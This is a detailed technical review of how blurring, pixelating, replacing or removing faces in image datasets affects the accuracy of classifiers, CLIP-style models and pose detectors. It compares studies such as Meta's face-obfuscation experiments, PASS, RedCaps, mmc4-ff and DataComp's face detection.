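Pixelation didn't lower the ImageNet score, and the four methods ranked in the same order as in Meta's ResNet-50 experiment, from best to worst: pixelation, DP-Pix, overlaying, blurring. Two random orderings would match only one time in 24, so pixelation's lead over blurring looks less like luck than it did from the classifiers alone. Some of the gaps are tiny, though, with overlaying only 0.03 points ahead of blurring here, and nobody has explained why blurring would come last.

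### Better at traffic signs?

The largest change in the table is on GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs, where the model trained on images with blurred faces scored 3.46 points higher. There is no obvious reason why hiding faces would help a model recognise traffic signs. Overlaying, which also hides faces, lowered the score by 2.58 points, leaving the two treatments about six points apart.

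The most likely explanation is that GTSRB is a very noisy test. *Demystifying CLIP Data* compared five ways of balancing the subjects in the training data, and GTSRB accuracy ranged from 34.8% to 41.4%. Three of the five differed only in how many image-text pairs they allowed per subject. Among those three, GTSRB accuracy varied by 5.4 points, while ImageNet accuracy varied by only 0.1.

Zero-shot testing probably contributes to this. The model never trains on the sign categories and instead compares each photograph with a written description of every sign. If training slightly changes how the model represents one description, it can start misclassifying many photographs of that sign at once. Because these errors occur together, they cancel out less than the nearly independent errors of the classifiers in the previous section.

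This makes the 2.11-point loss on CIFAR-100 hard to interpret. Blurring could plausibly reduce accuracy on the five of the test's 100 categories that are people (baby, boy, girl, man and woman), but they make up only 500 of the 10,000 test pictures. Accuracy on them would have to drop by 42 points to account for all 211 additional errors. Pixelation lowered accuracy on the same test by only 0.10 points, which also suggests that missing faces weren't the main cause.

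The average of the four tests isn't very informative because it depends heavily on the traffic-sign test. Blurring lowers the average by less than 0.1 points with that test included, but by 1.24 points without it, the worst result of the four methods. Mahloujifar and colleagues call the effect of all four methods negligible. That is reasonable for ImageNet, but single runs on four tests can't show that the effect is negligible for image-text models in general.

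### Comparisons between published models

Developers have released other models trained on blurred faces, but few allow a clean comparison with a model trained on clear ones. All the MetaCLIP models in *Demystifying CLIP Data* were trained on blurred faces, and the paper's main results compare them with rival models, not with the same models trained on clear faces. The ViT-B/32 trained on 2.5 billion pairs reached 67.6% on ImageNet, almost three points more than Meta's 2025 model trained on clear faces. The two models used different versions of the data, and their other differences evidently affected accuracy more than blurring did.

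Developers often connect CLIP's image network to a language model, which can then answer questions about pictures. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a system built on a MetaCLIP network averaged 40.68 over eleven tests, and one built on OpenAI's CLIP, with an image network of the same size, averaged 40.51. Blurring clearly didn't do MetaCLIP severe damage, but MetaCLIP had learned from about six times as many captioned pictures as OpenAI's model, and the additional data could have made up for any harm from blurring.

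### Names, smiles and descriptions

Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that their classification tests don't require information from the face. They then used two harder tests, outlining objects and estimating poses, but those don't involve naming people or recognizing their emotions either.

*Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets* (2023) describes an experiment that measured how often CLIP models could identify celebrities without further training, using CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities. Running the same test on Meta's five models would show how much of this ability each treatment removes. Whether a drop counts as damage depends on the model's purpose. It would be a nuisance for a newspaper searching its photo archive, but a developer worried about people using the model to identify strangers might welcome it.

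Some indirect evidence about expressions comes from FER-2013, a test in which the model has to match a face to an emotion. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for MetaCLIP, OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. CLIP and OpenCLIP were each trained on about 400 million image-text pairs, in which the faces were, as far as anyone knows, unblurred.

| Model size | MetaCLIP, 400M pairs | MetaCLIP, 2.5B pairs | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP |
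|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 35.9 | 48.3 | 46.6 | 48.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 44.6 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 46.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 46.5 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 54.3 |

When trained on 400 million pairs, MetaCLIP scores 8 to 11 points below OpenAI's CLIP on FER-2013, a test of recognizing facial expressions, even though its average over the 26 tests in *Demystifying CLIP Data* is higher. At the two smaller model sizes, it trails by more on FER-2013 than on any other test. We would expect this if blurring made expressions harder to learn.

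However, MetaCLIP mostly catches up when trained on 2.5 billion pairs, even though those faces were blurred too. It may have learned from drawings or from faces that the detector missed. The score is also unstable. The smallest model's accuracy ranged from 23.0% to 42.1% when only the balance of subjects in the training data changed.

Sun and colleagues compared similar models on nine other facial-expression datasets. They measured accuracy separately for each emotion and then averaged, so that common emotions didn't dominate. At the ViT-B/32 size, mean accuracy across the nine datasets was 30.7% for OpenAI's CLIP, 27.3% for MetaCLIP and 25.7% for OpenCLIP. MetaCLIP did worse than OpenAI's model on seven datasets but better than OpenCLIP on six. Google's SigLIP 2, a newer model, averaged 40.6%. The differences in data and training between these models are evidently large enough to hide a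 moderate effect of blurring, or to look like one.

The wording of the test adds more uncertainty. *CLIPER* (2023), a study of expression recognition, points out that a word like "happy" is also closely related to birthdays and champions. A model might detect a smile but fail to connect it with the word on the list.

Blurring seems to do less harm to other ways of describing people. In the Flickr30k test, models match captions with everyday photographs, mostly of people. MetaCLIP scored 70.1% with 400 million pairs, compared with 70.2% for OpenCLIP and 68.8% for OpenAI's model, all at the ViT-B/32 size. The captions mostly describe clothes and activities, which remain visible when the face is blurred. A caption about a worried woman would be harder to match, but some newer tests can't include many such captions because their builders hide faces too. Annotators for *LENS* (2025), a test of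 reasoning about pictures, blurred recognisable faces and other sensitive details or left out the picture.

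## Does it hurt tasks that are about people?

Blurring can badly hurt tasks that are about people, but only when faces are blurred in the task's own training pictures. The losses then range from almost nothing for finding pedestrians in street scenes to nearly a fifth of the score for locating people's joints in everyday photographs. A network that trains first on blurred faces and then on clear ones for its final task usually loses little or nothing.

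### Blurred faces first, clear faces later

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet networks on 5,000 clear headshots from CelebA to predict attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. They used only 5,000 because the full dataset is so large that pretraining on ImageNet brings no benefit. The scores below are average precision, the measure used in the husky example, averaged over the attributes (mAP).

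| Network | No ImageNet training | Clear ImageNet | Blurred ImageNet | Overlaid ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 41.8 | 55.5 ± 0.7 | 50.7 ± 0.8 | 52.5 ± 0.4 |
| ShuffleNet | 36.5 | 55.6 ± 1.2 | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 1.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 45.1 | 51.7 ± 1.9 | 51.8 ± 1.0 | 52.0 ± 0.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 49.4 | 55.6 ± 2.4 | 56.5 ± 1.9 | 56.4 ± 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.7 | 42.8 ± 0.9 | 50.9 ± 2.7 | 50.4 ± 0.5 |
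| VGG11 | 48.7 | 56.0 ± 0.7 | 57.4 ± 0.6 | 58.1 ± 0.9 |
| VGG13 | 47.2 | 58.4 ± 0.6 | 59.0 ± 0.5 | 58.2 ± 0.4 |
| MobileNet | 43.8 | 49.4 ± 0.8 | 49.9 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 1.3 |

On average, the eight networks did 0.5 points better with blurring, but without ResNet-50, the other seven did 0.6 points worse. ResNet-50 scored lower after training on clear ImageNet pictures than with no ImageNet training, so something probably went wrong in those runs.

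Yang and colleagues suggest that a network learns only general, low-level features from ImageNet and learns about faces during fine-tuning. That fits the six networks that lost nothing, but not AlexNet, which lost 4.8 points, more than four standard errors. ShuffleNet lost 3.1 points, about two standard errors. Missing faces don't neatly explain these two losses either, because both networks lost less with grey rectangles, which hide more of a face than blurring does. A more direct test would freeze the pretrained layers and train only the last one on CelebA, so the network couldn't make up for missing face features during fine-tuning.

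The results vary much less on PASCAL VOC, a test in which a model draws a box around each object and names it. A detector built on ResNet-50 scored 79.40 mAP after training on clear ImageNet pictures, 79.29 after blurred ones and 79.39 after overlaid ones. The scores for "person", one of the 20 categories, were 84.40, 84.80 and 84.47. These differences are all within the margin of error. As with CelebA, the faces in the fine-tuning pictures were clear.

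### Blurred faces in the task's own data

A company that films streets to train a driving system may have to blur the faces before anyone uses the pictures, so no later stage of training can use clear faces. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, simulated this with two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, and with COCO, a set of everyday photographs. They hid the faces in the training pictures, trained each model three times, and tested it on the original pictures.

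The table gives average precision for people. A predicted box or outline counts as correct only if it overlaps enough with the true one, and the score averages the results across looser and stricter overlap requirements.

| Task | People with a detected face | Clear | Blurred | Grey overlay | Synthetic face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining people, BDD100K | 7% | 32.0 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 31.6 |
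| Outlining people, Cityscapes | 25% | 35.0 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| Drawing boxes around people, COCO | 64% | 55.7 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 54.3 |
| Locating joints and facial points, COCO | 64% | 65.2 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 60.6 |

In the driving datasets, most people are small and many face away from the camera, so blurring removes little facial detail. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023), which describes another driving collection, also found no statistically significant loss when two different detectors were trained on blurred pictures and tested on clear ones. However, according to the literature review in *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval*, Zhou and Beyerer found in 2022 that blurring faces and licence plates in Cityscapes significantly reduced accuracy on pedestrians. Their models assigned a category to every pixel instead of outlining each person separately.

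On COCO, blurring lowered the score for locating joints and facial features by 11.7 points. Some of that drop is to be expected, since five of the 17 locations are the eyes, ears and nose. But the model also got worse at drawing a box around the whole person, which doesn't require locating facial features. Hukkelås and Lindseth think the model probably learns to treat a blurred patch as a sign of a person, and so misses people in the clear test pictures, where there is no blurring.

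Their experiment with whole bodies is consistent with this. When they blurred entire people in the Cityscapes training pictures, the score for outlining people fell from 35.0 to 2.1, presumably because the model had learned to find person-shaped blurs.

Blur can also cause false detections. *Evaluation of the Square Eyes Model as a Screening Tool* tested a model that detects digital devices in pictures from wearable cameras. The model sometimes mistook a blurred face with a square border for a device, but blurs without a border didn't seem to cause this mistake.

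A clear face may also help a model find the rest of the body. *DisguisOR* (2023) ran an existing pose model on operating-room pictures and found that obscuring heads made the model worse even at locating hips.

### Why were Meta's losses so much smaller?

Mahloujifar and colleagues also trained models on COCO with hidden faces, but their models lost far less accuracy. The tasks were segmentation, which means outlining objects of all kinds, and dense pose estimation, which matches a person's visible pixels to points on a standard model of the body's surface. GPS, the dense pose score in the last row, depends on how far each predicted point is from the true one along the body's surface.

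| Measure | Clear | Blurring | DP-Pix (4 × 4 blocks plus noise) | Pixelation (one block) | Overlaying (black) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, boxes | 38.6 | 37.7 | 37.8 | 38.0 | 37.7 |
| Segmentation, outlines | 35.2 | 34.5 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 34.4 |
| Dense pose, outlines | 66.9 | 65.7 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.0 |
| Dense pose, body points (GPS) | 63.5 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 61.2 | 61.0 |

On dense pose, the methods rank by how much of the face they keep, with blurring best and overlaying worst. In Meta's ImageNet tests, however, blurring had the lowest top-1 accuracy of the four. The dense pose ranking makes more sense if the face is useful for that task, but each score comes from a single run and the gaps are only 0.2 or 0.3 points.

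Segmentation scores for objects other than people must have fallen too. "Person" is only one of COCO's 80 categories, so its score would have to fall by 72 points to lower the average by 0.9 on its own. The review in the image retrieval paper describes a similar result from Lee and colleagues in 2024, who found that hiding people does extra harm to the recognition of objects that often appear with them.

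Blurring lowered scores by 1.8 points on Meta's dense pose test and by 11.7 on Hukkelås and Lindseth's test of joints and facial points. The difference in tasks may explain some of the gap. The edges of the blur probably don't explain much of it. Meta's blur fades out gradually and Hukkelås and Lindseth's stops abruptly, but the gap is similar for flat rectangles, which have hard edges in both studies. They lowered scores by 2.5 points in Meta's study and 13.2 in Hukkelås and Lindseth's.

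The test pictures are a more likely explanation. Hukkelås and Lindseth used unblurred ones, while Mahloujifar and colleagues don't say whether they hid the faces in their COCO test pictures. If they did, a model that had learned to look for blurred patches would still find them. Testing Hukkelås and Lindseth's models on blurred pictures would show how much of the 11.7 points comes from training on blurred pictures and testing on unblurred ones.

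*Effect of Face Blurring on Human Pose Estimation* (Jiang, Skalli and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of 43 people walking past four cameras and trained a network to locate 17 points on the body in three dimensions. The average error was 13.3 mm when faces were clear in both training and testing, and 13.0 mm when they were blurred in both. Results were slightly worse when faces were blurred in only one of the two.

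This is weak evidence that faces don't matter for pose, however, because most of the walkers were wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The blurring may also have helped the network locate the head. Jiang and colleagues used the recorded positions of the head and neck to place a blurred circle over each face, so the circle marked roughly where the head was. That could be why the error for the head fell from 13.8 to 11.1 mm, which accounts for most of the overall improvement.

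### Putting in a different face

If models perform worse because they were trained on blurred faces, one remedy is to replace the faces instead of blurring them. *DeepPrivacy2* (2022), a tool by Hukkelås and Lindseth, removes each face and generates a new one that fits the surrounding picture. The generator never receives the original face, so it can't copy it. Other tools modify the original face, which preserves expressions better but may also preserve traces of the person's identity.

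Training with synthetic faces gave a score of 60.6 on COCO's joints and facial points, recovering about 60% of the drop caused by blurring. Hukkelås and Lindseth suggest three reasons for the remaining loss. The generated faces are of limited quality. The generator doesn't receive the positions of the original eyes and nose, so the new face may not match the labels. It also produces faces at only 128 × 128 pixels, which is too coarse for 14,688 of the faces in the training set. Using a sharper generator for those faces raised the score to 60.8.

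Software also easily recognises synthetic faces as faces. In tests of *CIAGAN* (2020), an earlier replacement tool, two face detectors found almost all the new faces but none of the pixelated ones. Replacing the faces reduced a recognition system's success rate at identifying the people from over 70% to between 1% and 1.5%.

Replacing whole bodies is harder. On Cityscapes, training on DeepPrivacy2's synthetic bodies lowered the score for outlining people from 35.0 to 20.3, a large loss, though much smaller than the loss from blurring bodies. A newer diffusion-based method seems to do better. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports no loss in detecting people after training on its synthetic bodies, whereas training on DeepPrivacy2's reduced precision.

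Dinh and Jin also tested captioning with Unsafe2Safe (March 2026), their method of rewriting every identifying detail. They fine-tuned a model on rewritten COCO pictures and tested it on the originals. Its CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from 1.413 to 1.390 or 1.363, depending on the editing tool. With a tool that replaced only faces, the model scored 1.429, so the small loss probably comes from the broader editing.

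On OK-VQA, a test of answering questions about pictures, accuracy rose from 60.6% to as much as 70.9% after training on pictures rewritten to hide private details. It's hard to see why that would help so much, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Replacement has its own risks:

- **Missed pictures.** Unsafe2Safe rewrites only the pictures that its privacy check flags. In a test of that check, it found 97.5% of pictures with any kind of private detail, but only 85% when the criterion was faces alone.
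- **A different population.** In one comparison, an AI model judged 80% of the people in the original pictures to be white, but only 46% or 38% after rewriting. Dinh and Jin count greater variety as a privacy benefit, because it makes the original person's race harder to infer. It would mislead anyone who used the pictures to study who appears in a dataset.
- **Remaining clues.** The review in the retrieval paper describes a 2024 experiment by Stenger and colleagues, in which the risk of re-identifying someone after DeepPrivacy2 had replaced their face was 22 times that of random retrieval. Since the generator never sees the face, the clues presumably come from what is left around it, such as hair. Masking the face gave the strongest protection.

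### The closer to the face, the larger the loss

The retrieval paper's main experiment used CelebA portraits, in which the face takes up much of the picture. The researchers used DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, to find the portraits most similar to a given one. They treated the top 5% of results with clear faces as correct, then hid the faces in the database and measured how well the model still found the same portraits. A perfect match would score 100, and a random order about 5. Pixelation scored 73.2, blurring 67.3 and masking 31.0.

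These scores measure how much the results changed, which isn't quite the same as how much worse they became. The correct answers also came from the model trained on clear faces, which gives that model an advantage over any model trained on hidden ones. Gender classification has independent labels, and training on blurred faces raised its accuracy from 89.9% to 93.4% when the test faces were blurred too. But in the retrieval test, the model trained only on blurred faces scored 52.5 with blurred query pictures and 23.8 with clear ones, so a mismatch between blurred and clear pictures also hurts retrieval.

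Across these studies, the loss generally grows with how much the task depends on the face. Blurring lowers scores by almost nothing for detecting distant pedestrians, about 5 points for finding people in everyday photographs, and almost 12 for locating their joints and facial features. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Private is Private?* that age and ordinary expressions are relatively robust to changes in a face, that gaze and fleeting expressions are more fragile, and that the tiny changes in skin colour that reveal a pulse are the most fragile. One identity-hiding method they tested preserved the first two groups well but destroyed the pulse signal. By that reasoning, a model trained to recognise gaze or fleeting expressions from blurred faces should do worse than any of the pose models, but none of these studies trained one.

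## What is lost when images with faces are removed instead?

Removing images with faces takes much more out of a dataset than blurring the faces does. PASS, RedCaps and mmc4-ff lost between 9% and 40% of their images when faces or people were filtered out. The harm to a model seems small if other images replace the ones removed and the model sees people later in training, but it can be large if nothing replaces them. Of the three, only PASS measured this harm.

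### PASS: no people at all

Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) created *PASS* to replace ImageNet for pretraining. They considered blurring insufficient because the surroundings can still reveal who someone is and a reverse image search can still find the original photograph. They wanted images with no people in them, not even a hand.

The PASS dataset started from about 100 million Flickr photographs, of which 17 million had a permissive Creative Commons licence. Removing corrupted files and single-colour images, which were surprisingly common, left 10 million. Two detectors then searched these for people. RetinaFace looked for faces, with its threshold set at only 0.02 so that it flagged even very doubtful ones. Cascade R-CNN detects whole people, so it can also catch someone photographed from behind. After the flagged images were removed, six million remained.

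From these, Asano and colleagues took at most 80 per photographer, drew a sample of about 1.5 million, and paid an annotation company to look at every image, which took three weeks. The annotators flagged another 2%, mostly for car licence plates rather than people. Asano and colleagues checked 2,000 of the annotators' decisions and found two minor misses. At that rate, the final set of 1.44 million would contain about 1,400 missed images, but two misses are too few for a good estimate, and those two images may not have shown people.

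PASS has no labels, so Asano and colleagues used self-supervised learning for their main tests, in which a network learns from the pictures alone. The method they used most, MoCo-v2, trains the network to represent two altered crops of the same picture similarly to each other and differently from other pictures. The researchers then either froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its outputs, or fine-tuned the whole network.

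The last column of the table is for a control dataset, built the same way as PASS but without the filtering. 57% of its pictures contain people.

| Test | ImageNet | ImageNet without people | PASS | PASS with people kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories (frozen) | 67.5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
| Places, scenes (frozen) | 50.1 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 53.5 |
| Flowers (frozen) | 90.2 | 90.3 | 89.2 | 87.7 |
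| Herbarium, plant species (frozen) | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| PASCAL VOC, 4 examples per category (frozen) | 64.9 | 61.9 | 57.6 | 59.8 |
| COCO, boxes around all objects (fine-tuned) | 38.7 | 38.4 | 38.0 | 38.2 |
| COCO, boxes around people (fine-tuned) | 55.5 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 55.6 |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison, because their pictures come from the same source. Removing people changed no score by more than 2.2 points. It slightly improved scores on flowers and other plants, perhaps because more plant pictures replaced the ones removed. PASS and the version with people both trail ImageNet by 8 points on ImageNet's own categories, so removing people can't be the main reason. Each network had only one pretraining run, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

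PASS gave the best result in eight of the 13 frozen tests that Asano and colleagues count, leaving aside networks tested on the dataset they had learned from. After fine-tuning on COCO, it came within one point of ImageNet for both boxes and outlines. On dense pose, PASS scored 64.9 and ImageNet 65.0. But COCO contains many images of people, so these networks had seen people before the test. Asano and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't learn about human pose from PASS alone.

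They also had far more pictures than they needed, so they could replace each one they removed. Training on all six million people-free pictures instead of a random 1.28 million raised accuracy on ImageNet's categories from 58.7% to 61.3%. The larger run also took more training steps, which may explain part of the gain. Even so, a builder who can't replace the removed pictures probably loses some accuracy from having fewer.

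### ImageNet without its people

In the ImageNet experiment, Asano and colleagues removed every picture in which Yang and colleagues had marked a face, then used their own detectors to find and remove pictures showing other people or body parts. They did not replace the removed pictures. Models trained without labels lost only 1.9 points of accuracy on ImageNet and none on scenes or flowers. The loss was much larger for training with labels, where accuracy fell from 76.3% to 69.1% on ImageNet and from 51.5% to 40.0% on scenes.

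Part of the loss on ImageNet arises because some categories lose most of their training pictures. Removing pictures with faces leaves only about 30 of bridegroom's roughly 1,300, and 106 categories lose more than half of theirs, even before the person detector runs. A network trained with labels then has to recognise these categories in test pictures that still contain people. A network trained without labels learns the categories only in the final step, when Asano and colleagues train the classifier on the full ImageNet, including the pictures of people.

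The drop on scenes is harder to interpret. When the researchers trained a different simple classifier on 16 pictures per scene, the same two networks differed by 4.2 points instead of 11.5. In the larger test, they kept the settings designed for MoCo-v2, and they warn elsewhere that the wrong settings can badly lower a network's score. The network trained with labels on images that included people was also publicly available, so differences in training may have contributed to the gap.

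Asano and colleagues conclude that excluding people has almost no effect on later tasks, even on ImageNet. This holds for their fine-tuned networks. When the networks were first trained with labels, removing people lowered the COCO box score by only 0.4 points and the dense pose score by 0.2. It doesn't hold for a network trained with labels and used without fine-tuning. Removing people lowered the ImageNet score of such a network, a ResNet-50, by 7.2 points, while blurring faces lowered it by only about half a point in Yang and colleagues' experiment with the same type of network.

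### RedCaps: choose places with few faces

A dataset builder can also avoid most faces before running a detector. For *RedCaps*, Desai, Kaul and colleagues (2021) collected 12 million captioned pictures from 350 subreddits, Reddit's topic-specific forums. They chose the subreddits by hand, including ones for roses, dachshunds and trains, and left out those that mainly share selfies or celebrity pictures.

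They then ran RetinaFace with a threshold of 0.9, much less strict than the one for PASS, and removed 1.2 million of their 13.4 million pictures. Of 5,000 removed pictures they checked, only 1,615 (32%) showed a face. Most of the others showed masked faces, statues or animals. A masked face still belongs to somebody, so not all of these pictures were harmless. Among 50,000 of the remaining pictures, they found 79 with an identifiable face, which suggests about 19,000 in the whole dataset.

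These counts also show how much the choice of subreddits helped. If 32% of the removed pictures had faces, about 390,000 did. Adding the 19,000 that remained gives roughly 410,000 pictures with faces, or 3% of the collection before filtering, compared with 17% of ImageNet. The detector found about 95% of these pictures, or slightly less if the second check missed faces that were visible but not identifiable.

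Desai and colleagues didn't train a model with the removed pictures put back, so the face filter's effect on performance is unknown. They compared captioning models trained on RedCaps and on Conceptual Captions, a set of pictures and descriptions from the wider web. The RedCaps model averaged 26.8% on seven zero-shot tests, compared with 12.0% for the other. It did far better on food and pets but 6.5 points worse on scenes. A dataset with few faces can be useful, but these two datasets differ in too many other ways to tell what the faces would have added.

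Removing images with faces may also distort what a model learns about words for people. In RedCaps, words such as "guy", "baby" and "boy" often accompany pictures of pets, so a model trained only on RedCaps might learn "boy" as a word for a dog.

### mmc4-ff: a quick imitation of a detector

To build mmc4-ff, *Multimodal C4* had to filter 571 million images, and running RetinaFace on all of them would have taken too much computation. Instead, it ran RetinaFace on a sample of 60,000 and used the results to train a much faster classifier. CLIP's image network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the classifier uses a weighted sum of them to estimate the probability that RetinaFace would find a face. The classifier doesn't locate the face, which isn't necessary for removing whole images.

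They set the cutoff so that the classifier caught 95% of the images in which RetinaFace had found a face. Recall over all images that contain faces could be different, because RetinaFace may have missed some. If RetinaFace found 90% of the images with faces, and the classifier caught none of the others, true recall would be 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. A stricter cutoff would mostly have made the classifier match RetinaFace more closely, including its mistakes.

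About 65% of the images remained, or 375 million. The images were part of web pages, and the number of pages also fell, from 101 million to 78 million. The amount of text fell by almost a quarter, presumably because pages that lost all their images were dropped.

The builders then checked 912 of the surviving images and found a mostly unobscured face in 23 of them (2.5%). Twelve of these showed only tiny or motion-blurred faces, and one showed a painting of Marilyn Monroe. The builders judged that six images showed a plausibly identifiable face, including two models in advertisements and a passer-by in a city street. At these rates, the whole dataset would contain about 9 million images with a mostly unobscured face and about 2.5 million with a plausibly identifiable one.

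They also found recognisable faces in 28.3% of a sample from the full corpus, which implies that about 162 million images in the corpus had faces. If 9 million of these remained after filtering, the filter removed about 153 million. It removed 196 million images in total, so about 43 million of those had no recognisable face. The sample had only 836 images, so this estimate could easily be wrong by 20 million.

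### Why strict filters discard harmless pictures

A detector gives clear portraits high scores and most landscapes very low ones. In between are small or half-hidden faces, along with statues, dogs and dolls. Lowering the threshold removes more of the difficult faces but also more of the things that resemble them. Suppose a pool has 1,000 pictures, 300 of them with a face, and a builder tries three thresholds:

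| Threshold | Face pictures removed | Face pictures left | Harmless pictures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 240 | 60 | 7 |
| Medium | 285 | 15 | 35 |
| Low | 297 | 3 | 140 |

Going from high to medium removes 45 more face pictures and 28 more harmless ones, a trade-off many builders would accept. Going from medium to low removes only 12 more face pictures but 105 more harmless ones, almost nine for each face picture.

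The share of faces in the pool also matters. If only 30 of the 1,000 pictures had a face, the medium threshold would remove about 29 of them and 49 pictures without faces. Most of the removed pictures would then have no face, even though the detector hadn't changed. This is probably the main reason two thirds of the pictures removed from RedCaps had no real face, compared with perhaps a fifth for mmc4-ff.

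| | PASS | RedCaps | mmc4-ff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images before face or person detection | 10 million | 13.4 million | 571 million |
| Share removed | about 40% | 9% | 34% |
| Misses in a sample of the result | 2 in 2,000, of any kind | 79 in 50,000 | 23 in 912 |
| Tested a model with and without people? | Yes | No | No |

The low threshold made sense for PASS because Asano and colleagues needed only 1.4 million of their 10 million images. PASS also used human annotators, who would need about 14 years to check the 375 million images in mmc4-ff at the same speed.

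Removing every CommonPool image that has a face box would also discard images without faces. In *Who's in and who's out?*, an audit of how filtering changes that pool, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) noticed that the boxes often contain no human face.

### What blurring keeps

If pictures of violinists are removed because they show faces, a model has to learn about violins from pictures of shop displays and open cases. It can still learn what a violin looks like, but it may have trouble recognizing one that someone is playing. Blurring the faces instead keeps the violin, the bow and the hands holding them in the training data. Removal causes the same problem for clothes, sports and most other things that people use.

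One technical advantage of removal is that a model trained without images of people can't learn to treat a blurred patch as a sign of a person, as models seem to have done in Hukkelås and Lindseth's experiments. But removal also leaves nothing to train on for anyone who wants a model that finds people.

Removing images also protects people better than blurring when the detector finds a face, because it removes the body, the clothes and the room along with the face. When the detector misses a face, removal protects no better than blurring.

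Developers can combine deletion and blurring. *Granite Vision* (2025), which describes a small model for business use that works with images and text, deleted sexual abuse material and data with unclear licences but only blurred faces. Developers could also delete pictures with high-confidence face detections and blur the detected area in those with low-confidence ones, so that a false detection would be more likely to blur part of a picture than to remove all of it. PASS, RedCaps and mmc4-ff did not use this second approach.

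### Who and what disappears

Removing images of people also changes what else a dataset shows, because people appear more often with some subjects than others. Weddings, team sports and crowded markets mostly disappear, while empty landscapes and close-ups of food remain. In a related study of an image generator, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) found that removing pictures of children also made playgrounds harder to generate and changed how the model depicted a "mother".

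Removing images with faces doesn't correct a dataset's existing imbalances. The PASS pictures with location data come mostly from the United States, Europe and Japan, and Asano and colleagues warn against assuming that the dataset is free of bias just because it contains no people.

An automatic filter can also worsen such imbalances unintentionally. Hong and colleagues studied the CLIP filter that keeps the best-scoring 30% of CommonPool pairs. They used Amazon's Rekognition to label about 11,000 single-face pictures as male or female. Pictures labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% after. Captions that mentioned gay, bisexual or transgender people also failed the filter more often than captions with other identity terms.

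This filter scores how well captions match pictures and doesn't detect faces, so its results don't apply to mmc4-ff or RedCaps. A perfect face filter would treat everyone alike by removing them all, but a real detector misses some people, who are unlikely to be a random sample, and their images stay in the dataset.

### Should builders remove everybody?

Hong and colleagues set out a case for removing all people from web-scale datasets, mainly because a generator can produce sexual images of children even if its training data contains none. It can combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from sexual pictures of adults, so deleting known abuse images doesn't solve the problem. A generator trained on data without people would have much less to combine, and it would also be less able to make deepfakes of politicians. OpenAI filtered GLIDE's data for similar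 reasons.

The argument for removing images with faces is much stronger for generators than for classifiers, which don't produce pictures of anybody. But Creţu and colleagues point out that a generator that can't depict people is far less general than any existing commercial or open model. A developer might accept that loss in a tool that designs furniture or landscapes, but hardly in one that illustrates news stories or children's books.

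Hong and colleagues also object that automatic removal can't guarantee that everyone is gone, because face and person detectors make mistakes, and make more of them for some groups than for others. They list removal as one of several options, including a research-only licence, rebuilding the dataset from vetted sources, and withdrawing it, and they don't regard any of these as a complete solution.

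Differences in error rates between groups matter more as a filter gets better overall. If two groups appear equally often in a dataset, and a detector misses 2% of one group's faces and 6% of the other's, the second group will make up three quarters of the faces left unprotected after filtering.

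## How many faces do the detectors miss?

The detector behind CommonPool missed real faces in at least 100 million of the pool's 12.8 billion images, and perhaps in nearly twice as many. Most of these faces are small, and they tend to be dark, but some show a person clearly. In some of ImageNet's hardest categories, crowdworkers who checked an automatic detector's output fixed only a little over half of its misses.

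### Shrinking pictures to save computing

CommonPool's builders had to search 16.8 billion downloaded pictures, so they needed a detector that used little computation. They chose SCRFD-10G, one of a family of detectors that Guo, Deng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Sample and Computation Redistribution for Efficient Face Detection*. The "10G" refers to the roughly ten billion arithmetic operations it performs on a picture of 640 × 480 pixels, the size it was designed for.

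Gadre and colleagues reduced the computation further by padding each picture to a square and shrinking it to 224 × 224 pixels. That is about a sixth as many pixels as 640 × 480, and the computation a detector like this needs is roughly proportional to the number of pixels.

Shrinking the pictures brings this saving but makes small faces harder to detect. A face might be 60 pixels wide in a photograph 1,200 pixels wide. The builders' download step first reduced every large picture to at most 512 pixels on its longer side, which would leave that face 26 pixels wide. Shrinking the picture again to 224 pixels would leave the face 11 pixels wide. SCRFD looks for faces by adjusting a grid of reference boxes, called anchors, and its smallest anchor is 16 pixels wide. It can find some smaller faces, but an 11-pixel face is hard to detect.

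Guo and colleagues measured how shrinking pictures affects the accuracy of TinaFace, a slower competing detector. On the hard part of WIDER FACE, a benchmark with many tiny faces, its average precision fell from 91.4% with pictures at roughly their original size (about 1,024 pixels) to 81.4% at 640 pixels. CommonPool's builders shrank their pictures to well below 640 pixels.

CommonPool's images are easier, though. Most have no face, and Gadre and colleagues note that most are already around 224 pixels on a side, so the detector had nearly all the original detail. The missed faces should be concentrated in large photographs with small faces.

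The 224-pixel limit also matters less for DataComp's own CLIP models, which train on pictures of that size. If shrinking a picture blurs a face for the detector, it blurs the face for those models too. But a person who opens the full-size picture, or a developer who trains a model at a higher resolution, gets detail that shrinking removed from the detector's copy.

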